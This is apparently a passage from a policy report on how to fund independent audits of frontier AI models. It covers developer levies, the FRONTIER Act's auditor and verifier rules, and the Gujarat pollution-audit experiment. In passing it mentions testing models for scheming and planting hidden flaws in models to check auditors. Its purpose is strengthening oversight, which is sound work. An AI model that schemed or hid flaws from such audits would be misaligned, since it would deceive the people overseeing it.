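None of these funders would spend everything on computing, since salaries come first. But running this test for each of the 72 yearly audits imagined earlier would cost only about $11 million. The field as a whole can afford that, though a small group may not be able to pay $155,000 for one test.

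### A levy on developers

A compulsory levy would make developers pay without letting them choose who gets the money. Brundage and colleagues list it among the alternatives to payment by the audited company, along with funding from insurers, pools run by regulators, and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They think even a small levy could sometimes pay for a substantial expansion of auditing, but they recommend more research before anyone chooses a funding model.

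A rough calculation supports their claim about size. The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress, defines a "very large" developer partly as one that spends at least $10 billion on AI over three years, an average of $3.3 billion a year. A levy of 0.1 percent on four companies that spent exactly that much would raise $13.3 million a year, enough to pay for all 72 tests.

A levy charged per audit would give a developer a reason to resist each one, whereas a levy on its total spending would be the same however many times auditors tested its models. The body that collects the money should have no say over which audits go ahead, or the largest payer may expect influence in return.

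Brundage and colleagues point out that insurers have a financial reason to want accurate answers. But an insurer whose policy pays out at most $100 million loses the same amount in a $100 million accident as in a $10 billion one, so it has little reason to pay for tests that distinguish between them.

### Payment under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require outside checks but leave developers to hire and pay the people who do them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the bill has six sponsors from both parties and went to two House committees on 23 July 2026.

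The bill would require a "large" developer, one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results, and neither may have a financial interest in the other.

A "very large" developer, meaning one with revenue above $5 billion as well as the $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether the framework itself is good enough and report at least every six months to the developer and the government at the same time. The department would have 180 days to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest and sources of funding.

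Developers would pay the government fees that cover only the cost of registering them. The bill provides no public money or computing for auditors. It gives verifiers a right of access to records, staff and systems, but unlike the European Commission's new powers, it doesn't mention a minimum rate at which a model must answer queries.

King sees developers' freedom to choose their verifier as a strength, because verifiers would compete for business and no developer would want one with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive. That is probably true, but a developer might also avoid a verifier with a reputation for finding problems.

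The bill addresses this through licensing. The Commerce Department could revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The bill also makes verifiers almost immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, so the risk of losing the licence would have to be their main incentive to stay honest.

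Under the bill, the Comptroller General, who heads the government's audit office, would report each year on verifiers' independence from the AI industry, so Congress would at least learn how well this worked.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing who pays auditors makes them more honest comes from India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a reform of factory pollution audits in Gujarat.

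Since 1996 Gujarat had required highly polluting plants to submit an audit every year, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200. That was less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that auditors never took some of them.

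The experiment ran for two years and covered all 473 plants in two industrial regions that came under the rules for private auditors. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

1. A random draw decided which auditor each plant had to use.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
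3. An independent technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings. Auditors knew that the chance of a repeat was 20 percent.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate the repeat visits showed them to be.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring more honest people.

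The plants' average emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or 28 percent according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* from J-PAL, the four economists' research network. The fall was mainly in water pollutants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Industrial Pollution Regulations in India*, and was largest at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because the experiment introduced all four changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. Nobody knows whether a central pool would have worked without the random draw and the repeat visits.

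Gujarat's later choices suggest that its regulator cared most about who picks the auditor. In 2015 it introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state. Plants still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price and without choosing the auditor. J-PAL gives no measurements of how well the statewide version works.

Credit ratings provide some evidence from a business closer to AI auditing. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

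### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors, and AI differs from pollution in several ways that matter here.

Choosing auditors by random draw requires enough qualified candidates. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people worldwide work full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI, and their organisations specialise. If only one independent group can test properly for scheming, a draw for that test would always pick that group. The draw could instead select which claims to test, or which finished audits a second team repeats.

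Repeat checks are easier for AI models than for factories in one way. A factory's emissions change from week to week, but a second team can run the same tasks on the same model weights if someone has kept them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, which could serve the same purpose as Gujarat's unannounced visits.

However, repeat checks are less likely to reach an auditor that carries out few audits. A Gujarat audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each plant had a 20 percent chance of a repeat visit, a team that falsified all 15 reports had a 96 percent chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that carries out two audits a year would have only a 36 percent chance. To raise that to 96 percent, a funder would have to repeat about 81 percent of the audits. For the 72 tests in the earlier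 example, about 58 repeats would cost another $9 million and raise the levy from 0.1 to about 0.15 percent.

Rewarding accuracy is harder, because it requires a right answer to compare with. In Gujarat, auditors took pollution readings that could be compared with a legal limit. The standard in the FRONTIER Act is whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's benefits to outweigh it, and two honest verifiers could disagree about that.

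Auditing games offer a partial solution. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying for information secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A funder could do this by occasionally giving an auditor a model with a planted flaw, like those in *AuditBench*. The auditor would then have to treat every model as if it might have one. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than a natural one, and planting one in a closed-weight model would need the developer's help.

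AI evaluators may also report more accurately to begin with than the Gujarat auditors, who often invented numbers. There is no comparable evidence against METR or Apollo Research. The concern is that they might soften their wording or avoid pressing some questions, and repeating their tests wouldn't reveal either.

The factories cleaned up because a regulator could fine them or shut them down. Honest reports about AI would have a similar effect only if someone acted on them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but in less urgent cases an unwelcome report might change little.

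Even with very few auditors, the fee has to cover the cost of the test. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to skip readings because their fee was less than the readings cost. An AI auditor whose fee doesn't cover 30,000 rollouts likewise has a reason to run fewer. Paying for computing separately, by voucher or allocation, would prevent this.

### Depending on a ministry

A public facility could make evaluators dependent on a ministry instead of on developers. Ministries have their own interests in AI, since they want investment from the same companies and may use those companies' models.

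Leicht expects the US government to use any control it gets over access to frontier models for its own political and strategic ends. If a model can find software flaws, for example, an intelligence agency might want to exploit them before anyone fixes them. An evaluator who used a government machine to discover those flaws could come under pressure to keep quiet.

Leicht also recommends that other countries offer American companies cheap energy for data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. A government could include access for auditors in such a deal. But a ministry might not welcome a damaging report on a company it was negotiating with.

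Public money can also disappear quickly, as the $100 million a year for CAISI did between one draft and the next. A levy that goes directly to an independent body would be safer than a yearly budget, although a legislature could still repeal it.

Gujarat's software assigns auditors automatically, so neither the regulator nor the plants choose who audits whom. A partial lottery for machine time would likewise make it harder for an official to favour a gentler evaluator.

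Having several funders helps too, because an evaluator that gets all its computing from one ministry could not survive losing that support. METR gets some of its money from the UK AI Security Institute and a small part from a contract with the European AI Office, but it has enough other donors that it could probably survive losing either.

Evaluators who use a public machine should therefore have some cash as well. If the ministry withdrew its machine time, about $155,000 would be enough to finish one of the week-long tests on rented chips, provided the model is open-weight. An evaluator can't move a closed-weight model to rented chips, so the evaluator's agreement with the facility should guarantee that an approved audit can finish.
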